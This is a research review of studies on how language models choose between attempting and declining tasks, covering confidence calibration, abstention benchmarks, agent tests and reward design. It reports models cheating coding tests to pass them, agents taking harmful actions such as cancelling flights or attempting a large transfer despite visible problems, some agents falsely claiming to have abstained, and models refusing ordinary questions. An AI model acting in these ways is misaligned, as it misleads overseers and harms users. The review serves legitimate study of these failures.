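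They also calculated normalized utility, which is the average score divided by 1 + λ. This keeps the largest penalties from swamping the rest. At a penalty of 10, a correct answer is worth about 0.09, a wrong one about −0.91, and an abstention 0. These are some of the results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Normalized utility | Normalized utility had it followed its stated confidence |
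|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | 0.256 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 0.192 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.907 | 0.148 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.847 | 0.619 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | 0.403 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 0.761 | 0.119 | −0.610 | −0.033 |

GPT-5-mini's choices matched its stated confidence on only about a quarter of the questions. If they had always matched, it would have avoided most of its losses.

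But policy consistency can be misleading on its own. A model that answers every question is consistent whenever its stated confidence is above the threshold, so it could get a perfect score by always claiming to be certain. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest consistency of the ten models but was badly overconfident. Even if it had followed its stated confidence, it would have lost far more than GPT-5-mini.

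The measure also treats near misses and large errors alike. Wang and colleagues report a second figure, normalized regret, that accounts for how far the stated confidence was from the threshold. It implies that when GPT-4.1-mini made an inconsistent choice, its confidence was about 7 percentage points from the threshold on average, compared with about 46 points for GPT-5-nano. A model that gives 95 percent confidence and answers when the threshold is 99 percent may be using round numbers, but rounding is a less plausible explanation for GPT-5-nano's inconsistent choices.

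The gains in the last column of the table also need careful interpretation. Every model would have scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam by following its stated confidence, but all ten would still have scored below zero, the score for abstaining on every question. GPT-5-nano would have come close to zero because its confidence was rarely high enough to justify an answer. Its large gain therefore shows that answering lowered its score, but not that its stated confidence could identify the questions worth answering.

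The evidence that stated confidence was useful is slightly better on GPQA Diamond. At penalties of 10 or more, three of the ten models would have scored just above zero by following their stated confidence, and the best score would have been 0.007. On the school mathematics problems, GPT-5-nano would have done slightly worse by following its stated confidence, because that confidence was too low.

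### Why the two results differ

The experiments differ in several ways that could affect a model's choice:

| | Barkan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Paid software contracts | An exam |
| Payment for declining | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for success | 1 dollar | 1 point |
| Penalty for failure | 1 dollar | 0.1 to 100 points |
| Lowest estimate that justifies an attempt | 0.50 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
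| Advice to decline when unsure | Always | In one of two prompts |
| Feedback | After each accepted contract | None |
| When the model states its confidence | Before writing code | Together with its answer |

The contract experiment corresponds to a RiskEval penalty of 1. Wang and colleagues also found that most choices agreed with stated confidence at penalties up to 5, and that consistency fell sharply only at 10 and above. Barkan and colleagues never changed the penalty, so they could not tell whether a model adjusts its threshold to the stakes or always uses the same one. A model that attempts every task it thinks it has at least an 80 percent chance of completing would look cautious at a penalty of 1, right at 4 and reckless at 100.

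The penalty doesn't explain everything. GPT-5-mini rarely abstained on Humanity's Last Exam even though its average confidence was 67 percent, so it can't have been using an 80 percent threshold. If Barkan and colleagues' method were applied to its choices, it would appear risk-seeking, whereas every model in the contract experiment appeared risk-averse. RiskEval tested a different set of models, which included GPT-4.1-mini but not GPT-4.1 or any Claude models. Still, the reversal is a reason to doubt that either experiment measured a stable attitude to risk.

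Advice to decline may have made the contractors more cautious, but it can't be enough on its own. The second RiskEval prompt told models to abstain if they weren't confident enough, and it had almost no effect. Wang and colleagues conclude that models have a deep-seated tendency to answer, but both of their prompts also told the model to provide its best answer, which could itself encourage an attempt. Feedback may have mattered more than advice in the contract experiment, since Sonnet 3.5 became selective only after some experience. However, GPT-4.1 received the same advice and feedback and hardly changed.

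The timing also differs. A contractor decides before doing the work, whereas an exam taker, particularly one that reasons first, may already have an answer and only have to choose whether to submit it. RiskEval therefore gives weaker evidence about self-assessment.

Both experiments also collected the confidence and the decision in one reply. In the contract experiment the number came first, so a model that had just written "90%" could base its yes or no on that text. The decision might then match the stated confidence mostly because the model kept its reply consistent, rather than because it acted on its original estimate. To rule this out, a researcher has to ask for the confidence and the decision separately.

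### Measuring confidence and choice separately

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and two larger open models, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. Each model first answered 1,000 factual questions with four options. The researchers measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the options. In a separate step, they showed the model its answer and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. They later presented the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. Although every question had a correct answer, the prompt warned that some might not and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

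GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 percent of the questions. An increase of 10 percentage points in its earlier confidence, measured from the option probabilities, lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 points. In all four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after accounting for the option probabilities. This is good evidence that models' stated confidence and choices are linked even when the two aren't in the same reply. But the link was weak. For GPT-4o, the confidence measured from the probabilities had a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 0 means no predictive value and 1 means perfect prediction. The analysis also excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained only 4 percent of the time, so the conclusion applies to models that were willing to abstain.

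To test whether confidence causes abstention, researchers compared Gemma's internal activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted the difference while it processed a question. Abstention fell from 66.5 percent with the strongest push toward low confidence to 7.0 percent with the strongest push toward high confidence. They estimated that about two-thirds of this effect came from changes in confidence and about a quarter from changes in the rule that turns confidence into a choice.

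That split depends heavily on how they defined confidence. They sorted the questions by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, so the difference they added may have contained a direct tendency to abstain as well as a belief about the answer. Their measure of the change in confidence also included the probability of abstaining, which is very close to the choice they were trying to explain. The experiment shows that a researcher can control abstention by intervening inside the model, but it is weaker evidence that belief alone is responsible.

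Finally, Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. These instructions included no payments, so a model only had to compare its confidence with a number rather than work out a threshold from a penalty. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was much too cautious. When its confidence was 80 percent, it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46 percent. RiskEval's models, by contrast, were not cautious enough.

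### Raising the payment for declining

Declining earned nothing in either of the two main experiments, so neither offered a real safe payment. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tests a scoring rule that does offer one. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and abstaining scores a stated amount between 0 and 1. Abstaining for 0.75 is therefore equivalent to taking a safe payment of 75 units instead of attempting a task that pays 100 for success and nothing for failure.

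Moon tested twelve versions of four small open models on 500 factual questions. When the safe score for abstaining rose from 0.5 to 0.9, average abstention should have risen, but it fell by 5.5 percentage points, from about 24 to 19 percent. Across a wider range of safe scores, models abstained at a lower score but answered at a higher one on an average of 13.5 percent of the questions. No fixed estimate of success can justify that reversal. The wording of the offer had a much larger effect than the safe score.

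Moon also asked for each model's confidence in a separate conversation from its decision. Models chose to answer only 6.2 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the safe score than when it was below. If they had followed their stated confidence, the difference would have been 100 points. Most stated values were close to certainty, so there was little variation for the choices to follow. The small positive link disappeared when Moon used a different grading method.

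Poor self-assessment was probably not the only reason for these failures. In another test, Moon showed the models an answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether they would give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the safe score, they averaged 0.037. Some models still relied partly on their own view of the answer. When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, the average rose to 0.182. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.46 when judging supplied answers, but raising the safe score from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention on ordinary questions by no more than 3.4 points.

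More capable models may respond better to changes in the safe score. Moon describes an earlier test by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models abstained more as the safe score rose. But at safe scores of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

Other studies use offers about events that don't depend on the model's performance. One prompt in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) offers a choice between a flat fee for handling a case and a payment that depends on a specified event. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) includes bets on scientific results that gain 19, 9, 4 or 2 points and lose 1, so they are worth taking if the chance of winning is at least 5, 10, 20 or 33 percent, respectively. These bets involve no task, so a model's eagerness to attempt tasks should have less influence on its choice.

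Neither of the two main experiments compared a model before and after post-training, so they can't show that training caused the mismatch between confidence and choice. Wang and colleagues suspect that training methods and public rankings fail to produce models that respond to risk. Kumaran and colleagues found that some models abstained much more readily than others, but leave open whether reinforcement learning, other training objectives or something else explains the differences. The newest models in the two experiments date from 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

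## Does training make models too eager to attempt tasks?

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring is a main reason models still state falsehoods confidently after post-training. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

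### When a guess costs nothing

Suppose a grader scores every response 0 or 1 and always scores an abstention 0. The test-taker knows that some response would earn the point but not which one. At least one answer therefore has a probability p above zero of being correct, and giving it earns p points on average. Abstaining earns 0, so giving the most likely answer is always better, even if p is one percent. In the decision rule, the safe payment and the penalty are both zero, so the threshold is zero too.

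If a model knows 60 out of 100 answers and has a 10 percent chance of guessing each of the others correctly, it scores 60 by abstaining on the 40 it doesn't know. If it guesses instead, it scores 64 and makes 36 errors on average.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may score below a passable answer that contains falsehoods. The nine include GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which supplied questions for RiskEval. If models have a habit of guessing on exam questions, it is likely to appear in RiskEval.

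However, the argument shows only that guessing is the best choice under this scoring. A model that had learned to maximize whatever score it was offered would stop guessing once abstaining earned enough points. An attempt bias appears only if the model learns to guess regardless of how answers are scored. Training with this scoring can't favor either lesson, because both lead to the same behavior on every question.

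Benchmarks also influence a model indirectly, through developers' decisions about which methods and models to keep. Reinforcement learning with automatic rewards influences it more directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that its standard reward follows the same scoring rule, giving one for a correct answer and zero for everything else.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target t and instruct the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and an error would incur a penalty of t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 for a target of 50 percent, 3 for 75 percent and 9 for 90 percent. (The paper prints 2 for 75 percent, which does not match its formula.) With a penalty of 3, the model that guesses on the 40 questions it doesn't know falls from 64 points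 to −44, while the one that abstains keeps its 60.

Stating the target matters because a model otherwise has no basis for deciding how cautious to be. An auditor could then compare accuracy and error rates across targets to see whether the model abstains when it should, without asking it for a probability. Wang and colleagues stated penalties in a similar way in RiskEval, and abstention barely changed. This suggests that current models adjust poorly to stated penalties. But the proposal is to change the tests that developers optimize for, and RiskEval involved no training, so it doesn't show how models would behave after that change.

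### What raters and reward models prefer

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, favor stated confidence regardless of an answer's quality. They took pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, a reward model benchmark, and attached a random confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even for the worse answer in a pair. When the worse answer had a high score and the better answer a low one, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without scores.

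Leng and colleagues also used a set of common-sense questions to compare assistants before and after preference training. The assistants' stated confidence was spread over the scale before this training and concentrated near the top afterward.

Their results on calibration are less clear than their summary suggests. They report expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after answers are grouped by stated confidence. For Llama 3 8B, ordinary preference training reduced this error in nine of twelve comparisons, but much of the reduction could come from more accurate answers. On school math problems with step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 55 to 74 percent while the error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence equals accuracy plus error, or about 99 percent both before and after training,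 so training had little room to raise it.

All this concerns stated confidence, which may not guide a model's choices. Preference training would produce eagerness only if raters preferred an attempted answer to an admission of ignorance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) claims, based on earlier work, that they often do and that a plausible fabrication therefore earns more reward than admitting ignorance. The best evidence on individual training stages partly suggests the opposite.

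### Abstention before and after reasoning training

That evidence comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions rest on false premises, some have no known answer, and others leave out necessary details. For example, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but does not state the dog's weight. The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Asking for clarification or pointing out the problem counts as abstaining. A small language model graded the responses and agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time.

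Kirichenko and colleagues compared openly released versions of Tülu 3 saved at successive stages of post-training from a Llama 3.1 base model. Training on example answers and then on preferences increased abstention on most kinds of question, but the last stage, reinforcement learning with automatic rewards, reduced it. On questions with missing context, abstention instead fell sharply during training on example answers. The researchers suspect that the examples included few such questions.

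In this series, preference training did not make the model answer more readily overall. The drop came at the stage that rewarded correct answers to math problems and verifiable instruction-following, as the guessing argument predicts. But this is one family of models, and the training data changed along with the reward.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the assistants they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention was 24 percent lower on average in the reasoning models, and it fell even on the math and science questions that reasoning training is meant to help with. Both reasoning models learned by imitating worked solutions from other models, so the drop does not show the direct effect of rewarding correct answers. The imitated solutions may have contained few examples of giving up.

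Allowing s1.1 to reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

The models may have abstained less because they stopped noticing that information was missing. They often invented it, and a model that believes its invention has no reason to abstain. But their reasoning also contained more expressions of uncertainty than their final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. In such cases, a poor estimate of whether the problem can be solved isn't the main reason the model attempts it.

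A written instruction describing when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, without significantly increasing needless abstentions. The instruction therefore restored some of the abstention that training had removed.

### Agents that see the problem and carry on

An agent is a model that acts through software tools over many steps. If its developers reward it only for completing the task, the guessing argument applies at every step. Continuing has some chance of earning the reward, while stopping or asking a question earns nothing. The agent also has no reason to avoid side effects that don't affect its reward.

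In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well 17 models recognize when to stop. They built 263 pairs of tasks that were identical except for one change, such as a missing detail or a failed tool, that made it wrong to act in one version. On average, models acted correctly in 80.6 percent of the tasks they should have carried out and abstained correctly in 59.1 percent of the others.

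The gap overstates eagerness somewhat, because an abstention counted as correct only if the agent refused or asked for clarification. In 17.8 percent of the runs that called for abstention, the agent withheld the harmful action but never said so. In 19.7 percent it took the action without objecting, and in 2.6 percent it took the action and then claimed to have abstained.

Some failures must happen because the agent misses the problem, as with the reasoning models. But in tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74 percent of failures came after a tool had shown the agent the problem. Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to make a simulated $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the account held too little money.

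Newer Claude models abstained correctly more often than older ones by 13 percentage points, and newer Gemini models by 22. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at abstaining. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that abstained correctly more often (79.0 percent) than it acted correctly (76.5 percent). Post-training evidently doesn't have to make models too eager to attempt tasks, but comparing finished models can't show which part of their training made the difference.

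Rewards for passing tests can also teach a model to get around the task. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses coding problems whose tests can be passed only by cheating. Leading models often cheated, and stronger models generally did so more. If a menu pays for code that passes its tests, a model that expects to cheat successfully may attempt an impossible task while accurately estimating its chance of being paid. Its high switching point would then be weak evidence of its ability to program.

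### Offering a way out

An agent might persist only because nobody has told it that it may stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 144 simulated scenarios involving tools for banking, medical records, home security and the like. The users' requests were harmless but left out important details. In one group of runs, the agent received standard instructions. In a second, it was also told that it could quit at any time. In a third, it was told that it must quit if, for example, it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely.

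Another language model graded safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Results for six of the twelve setups show how much the models differed:

| Model | Quit rate: permission only | Quit rate: told when to quit | Safety: standard / permission / told when | Helpfulness: standard / told when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 34.0% | 72.2% | 1.01 / 1.46 / 2.22 | 1.05 / 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 29.9% | 57.6% | 0.89 / 1.27 / 1.87 | 1.16 / 0.85 |
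| GPT-5 | 0.7% | 11.8% | 1.78 / 1.75 / 2.11 | 1.96 / 1.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6% | 18.8% | 0.85 / 0.94 / 1.14 | 1.06 / 1.12 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.8% | 34.7% | 0.88 / 1.21 / 1.30 | 1.05 / 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.45 / 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.78 / 0.81 |

Across all twelve models, the average quit rate was about 10 percent when they only had permission to quit and 25 percent when they were also told when to quit. Safety rose by 0.17 points in the first case and 0.40 in the second, while helpfulness barely changed. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a "compulsion to act" that permission alone cannot overcome.

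The result also fits a simpler explanation, that agents were following instructions both when they were allowed to quit and when they were ordered to, with no compulsion to continue. A request to do something implies that the user wants it done. Permission to quit does little to change that, but an order to quit whenever harm is possible does. A low quit rate also doesn't always indicate eagerness. GPT-5 rarely quit, but even under the standard instructions it was safer than most of the other models were when told to quit. Llama 3.1 8B also rarely quit, and it was among the least safe.

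The agents were deciding whether an action was too risky or unclear, not whether they were likely to succeed, and they weren't paid for quitting, so the experiment can't be used to find a switching point. It does suggest that a menu should describe the safe option as a legitimate choice, since some models stopped in about a third of scenarios once they were explicitly allowed to.

### Four explanations for the same attempt

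A model that attempts a task when it should take the safe payment may be overconfident, may be treating the offer as an exam, may have failed to work out what the payments imply, or may be eager to help. Each explanation predicts a different response to a change in the offer:

| Explanation | Result that would favor it |
|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Telling the model its measured success rate brings its choices into line with the payments |
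| Exam habit | The model declines more often when the same problem, with the same odds and payments, appears as a job instead of a test question |
| Failure to process the penalty | The model makes similar mistakes with lotteries that don't involve its own performance, and fewer when the offer states the threshold outright |
| Eagerness to help | The model attempts more often when a user needs the result, at equal odds and payments |

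Overconfidence is common, but it can't fully explain why models attempt too much, because RiskEval's models answered even when their own stated confidence implied that they should abstain. Failure to process the payments probably explains part of the rest, since Moon's small models followed the safe score poorly even when they saw only numbers. But it can't explain the results on the unanswerable questions or the agent tasks, which offered no payments.

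The two remaining explanations, the exam habit and eagerness to help, are hard to tell apart. The agent tasks were mostly errands such as booking travel and managing files, so a habit limited to exam questions would not explain why models persisted with them. But rewards for completing such errands could have produced a similar habit.

Liu and colleagues found no sign that agents hold back more when a mistake would do lasting damage, as we would expect if they attempted tasks out of concern for the user. Models abstained correctly in 58.5 percent of the tasks that would have changed something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8 percent of those that only asked for information. This looks more like a general tendency to finish the job than a judgment about what would help.

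In a test of eagerness to help, a user who urgently needs a result may also suffer more from a wrong one, which is a reason to decline. The researcher should therefore state in the offer that a failed attempt would harm the user no more than declining would. The researcher should also measure the model's confidence separately with and without the urgent need, in case mentioning it changes the model's estimate.

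### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues tried to remove the incentive to bluff by changing the reward. Their method, RLCR, has a model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The model earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that result. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the average reward is

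p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term disappears when q equals p, so the model scores highest by reporting its confidence honestly. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also gains by choosing its best answer. Some scoring rules that reward honesty don't reward choosing the best answer. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50 percent chance of being correct, reported with honest confidence, scores 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. An answer that is certainly wrong, reported with zero confidence, scores 0, so the model would do better by answering wrongly on purpose.

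Under the matching-probabilities method, the chance of winning with a report of r was p × r + (1 − r²)/2. Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives exactly RLCR's average reward, so a model trained with RLCR has in effect practiced reporting its confidence under that method many thousands of times.

Damani and colleagues trained a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They compared RLCR with ordinary training for correct answers, then tested both on six other sets of questions:

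| Model | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary training made calibration worse on the other tasks, where it had hardly improved accuracy. RLCR roughly halved the original calibration error there, so its benefit partly carried over to new questions. The remaining average gap of 21 percentage points is still large enough to put a model on the wrong side of many thresholds.

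Leng and colleagues changed the reward in preference training instead. One of their methods gives extra reward for high confidence when an answer scores above the recent average, and for low confidence when it scores below. On the common-sense questions, without step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3 8B's calibration error was 0.05 with this method, compared with 0.17 under ordinary preference training, and accuracy stayed at about 77 percent. The method needs no answer key, but it relies on the reward model to judge the answers accurately.

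Both approaches train the confidence that a model reports. Neither reward includes an option to decline a task for a payment, so they don't train the model to use its confidence to make that choice. A developer could have ordinary software compare the reported confidence with the threshold and choose for the model, but this would not correct any bias toward attempting tasks in the model's own choices.

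Training with the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues propose would more closely match the choice between a safe payment and an attempt, because the best option would change with the stated penalty. Always attempting would lose points at high targets, and always declining would earn nothing. The model might still learn only how to respond to the phrase "90 percent confident". Testing it on a payment absent from training would show whether it had learned the general rule. A safe payment of 75 units against 100 for success has the same 75 percent threshold as a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, so a model that had learned the rule would make the same choice in both.

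## Does training make models turn down tasks they could do?

Post-training may also push a model away from attempting tasks. Suppose a model passes 64 percent of coding tasks of a certain kind. A researcher offers it either 50 units for certain or 100 units if its code passes. The attempt is worth 64 units on average, yet the model doesn't make it. The model may be choosing as though it were less able than it is, it may be avoiding gambles, or it may be refusing to take part. A single offer can't distinguish these reasons, but a few more can:

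| Why the model doesn't attempt the task | Switching point for the task | Switching point for a lottery with a 64% chance | Response when the safe payment is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modesty: it acts as though its chance were 45% | 45 | 64 | Attempts |
| Risk aversion: it values money by its square root | 41 | 41 | Attempts |
| Refusal of the task | None | 64 | Doesn't attempt |
| Refusal of the offer | None | None | Makes no choice |

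Refusing a task is a different problem from refusing to consider an offer. A model that won't write a password cracker may still choose between lotteries. Another model may respond to any bet by explaining that it is only an AI, yet write the same code when nobody mentions payment. The table leaves out modest language on its own because it doesn't necessarily change the switching point.

### Caution after 178 examples

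*AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) tested whether training a model to behave ethically also makes it avoid financial risk. The main experiment used Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023. The training data consisted of pairs of good and bad answers from BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models. There were 58 pairs on harmlessness, 59 on helpfulness and 61 on honesty. In a typical harmlessness pair, a user asks how to make a bomb, and the good answer is an apology and a refusal. The researchers trained one model on each set and a fourth on all 178 pairs.

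They then asked each model five questions, 100 times each. The first two asked about its attitude to risk, first by choosing a label and then by giving a rating from 0 to 10. In the third, the model had $10 and could bet any part of it on a gamble with a 67 percent chance of losing the bet and a 33 percent chance of winning two and a half times the bet. In the fourth, it chose among six options, ranging from a guaranteed 28 to an even chance of 2 or 70. The last asked how much of $100 it would put in a stock market fund rather than government bonds, on a scale from 0 to 10.

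| Average result | Starting model | Harmless | Helpful | Honest | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies choosing "risk-averse", out of 100 | 35 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stated willingness to take risks, 0–10 | 6.28 | 6.27 | 7.02 | 6.03 | 4.05 |
| Amount bet, out of $10 | 5.65 | 3.62 | 4.71 | 3.77 | 1.05 |
| Option chosen, from 1 (safest) to 6 | 4.50 | 4.05 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Share in the stock fund, 0–10 | 5.84 | 5.40 | 6.92 | 6.26 | 3.49 |

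The model trained on all three sets became more cautious on every measure. Results for the others were less consistent. The helpful model called itself risk-averse every time, but it rated its willingness to take risks higher than the starting model did and put more into the stock fund.

Ouyang and colleagues also told the models what attitude to adopt. When told to be risk-loving, the starting model bet an average of $8.76 (the paper's text has $8.16), the harmless model bet $9.00, and the combined model bet nothing in any of its 100 replies. They conclude that the training created a lasting aversion to risk that instructions cannot easily override, but training on harmlessness alone left the model fully responsive to the instruction.

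Some of the other results look more like fixed replies than caution. The honest model bet $4.01 when told to be risk-loving and $4.33 when told to be risk-averse. The combined model chose the second-safest of the six options regardless of the instruction. A strongly risk-averse model should have chosen the safest option, a guaranteed 28, at least when told to avoid risk.

Bets in the $10 gamble are also hard to interpret because its wording is ambiguous. If a winner keeps the stake and receives two and a half times as much on top, each dollar bet gains 15.5 cents on average and a risk-neutral chooser should bet everything, but if the payout includes the stake, each dollar loses 17.5 cents on average and the same chooser should bet nothing. A small bet could therefore reflect caution or a belief that the payout includes the stake.

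### A starting model with earlier training

Ouyang and colleagues call their starting point the base model, but it had already gone through some post-training. In the 2025 version of their paper, it is Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, which its developers had trained to follow instructions. An earlier version, *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024), names a different model, mistral-ft-optimized-1227, where "ft" presumably stands for fine-tuned. It calls this model unaligned, but also explains that the company OpenPipe had optimized it and that it was distinct from the original Mistral 7B. With either model, the experiment measures the effect of a little extra training on a model that had already had some, rather than the effect of turning a text predictor into an assistant.

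It is also unclear which model produced which results. The two versions name different starting models but report the same scores for them on the ethics questions: 56 percent for harmlessness, 50 percent for helpfulness and 47.37 percent for honesty. The 2025 version also gives two different results for attitude to risk under the same model name. In a survey of 50 models, 4 percent of that model's answers were risk-loving, while in the fine-tuning comparison the figure was 61 percent, excluding refusals.

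The models' self-descriptions after training also changed between versions. In the 2024 version, 98 percent of the combined model's answers described it as risk-averse, while almost all of the harmless and helpful models' answers described them as risk-neutral. In the 2025 version, every answer from all four models was "risk-averse". The 2025 version also worded the question differently and named a different starting model, so a model's self-description may depend heavily on either.

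It is hard to know what the models learned from only 178 examples. Ouyang and colleagues compare each trained model with its starting point, but they would also need a model trained on 178 examples with no ethical content to show how much of the shift came from ethics and how much from narrow retraining of a small model. The combined model shows signs of damage. Its score on a sentiment test fell from 70 to 17 percent and its score on riddles from 33 to 10 percent, although its scores on logic and common sense hardly changed.

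To check whether the effect extends beyond Mistral, the researchers gave the same training to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a Llama model and a Qwen model. Across all five models, a rise of 10 percentage points in the ethics score was associated with a drop of 2 to 8 percent in risk-taking, depending on the task. The calculation uses more than 2,000 replies per task, but it relates changes in risk-taking to only five changes in ethics scores, and Mistral's changes in both were among the largest. GPT-4o contributes little, because its ethics scores were already above 90 percent and fell slightly after training.

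The survey of 50 models offers weak support. Models that ranked as safer on an outside leaderboard tended to take fewer risks, but the ranking accounted for only about 9 percent of the variation in stated willingness to take risks. Finished assistants also varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bet $9.56 of its $10 on average, while Gemma 2 9B bet nothing but then put 7 of 10 into the stock fund. Post-training evidently doesn't push every model toward caution, and a model's caution on one task may not carry over to another.

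### Caution about odds is not modesty about ability

Every gamble in these experiments came with stated odds or historical returns. The model didn't have to write code or answer a question, so its opinion of its own ability had no bearing on the payment. If the combined model really had become more cautious, its attitude to risk changed, possibly without any change in how it judged its own ability.

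On a menu of safe payments, a model that is risk-averse but judges its chances correctly switches at the same payment for the task as for the matched lottery. Without the lottery, a researcher could easily mistake its early switch for a sign that it underestimates its chances. Barkan and colleagues inferred risk aversion from coding contracts, but those contracts depended on the model's own performance and the experiment had no lottery for comparison, so the models may instead have underestimated their chances.

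### Do models underrate themselves?

Tests that ask models to estimate their chance of success before they start a task mostly show overconfidence. *Blind Spots* (2026) describes such a test on terminal tasks, which an agent completes by typing commands to a computer. Every model was overconfident. GLM-5.2's estimates were the closest, at 13 percentage points too high on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. Qwen3.5-9B's were 38 and 41 points too high. All the models lowered their estimates on the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell.

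However, a model can be overconfident on average even if training has made it more modest. For example, it might overestimate its success rate by 40 points before post-training and by 15 points afterward. Overconfidence can also mask modesty when a model chooses between attempting a task and taking safe payments of different sizes. If a model with a true success rate of 60 percent estimates 75 percent but has learned to hold back by 15 units, it switches to the safe payment at 60, so its choices look perfectly calibrated because the two errors cancel.

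One way to check whether training has made a model less confident about every task is to look at the level of its estimated chances of success separately from their order. Researchers often measure the order with AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen task it solves than to a randomly chosen task it fails. Subtracting ten percentage points from every estimate would make a model less overconfident but leave its AUROC unchanged.

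In the coding tests by Barkan and colleagues, the more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the weaker ones. They also tended to have higher AUROC, meaning they were better at telling which tasks they could solve, and no other model family showed this trend. Lower confidence across all tasks could therefore explain some of the drop in overconfidence, but not all of it. Most Claude models were still worse at telling which tasks they could solve than several Llama and GPT models, so a drop in overconfidence does not by itself prove good self-knowledge.

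Models are sometimes underconfident. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence was too low on the school mathematics problems in RiskEval, the exam test with varying penalties. But neither that result nor the Claude trend shows what post-training did, because neither compares the same model before and after it. To test modesty directly, researchers would also need to ask the model whether it can do a task, have it try regardless of the answer, and count how often it succeeds after saying no.

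In 2024, Ouyang and colleagues found a related kind of denial in a risk survey. Models often declined to describe their attitude to risk, insisting that they were only AI language models. This reply doesn't underestimate any ability, but if a model gave it when offered a safe payment or a task, the researcher would have no decision to interpret.

### When models refuse the question

Such refusals were common in the 2024 survey, in which each of 30 models was asked 180 times whether it was risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving. The prompt included an instruction to answer as an investor rather than a language model assistant, because this made refusals less frequent. Even so, the models declined 2,532 of the 5,400 requests, or 47 percent.

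Ouyang and colleagues report the refusals but leave them out of the percentages for each attitude. This makes GPT-4 look 100 percent risk-neutral based on 18 answers, and Vicuna 13B look 100 percent risk-averse based on 2.

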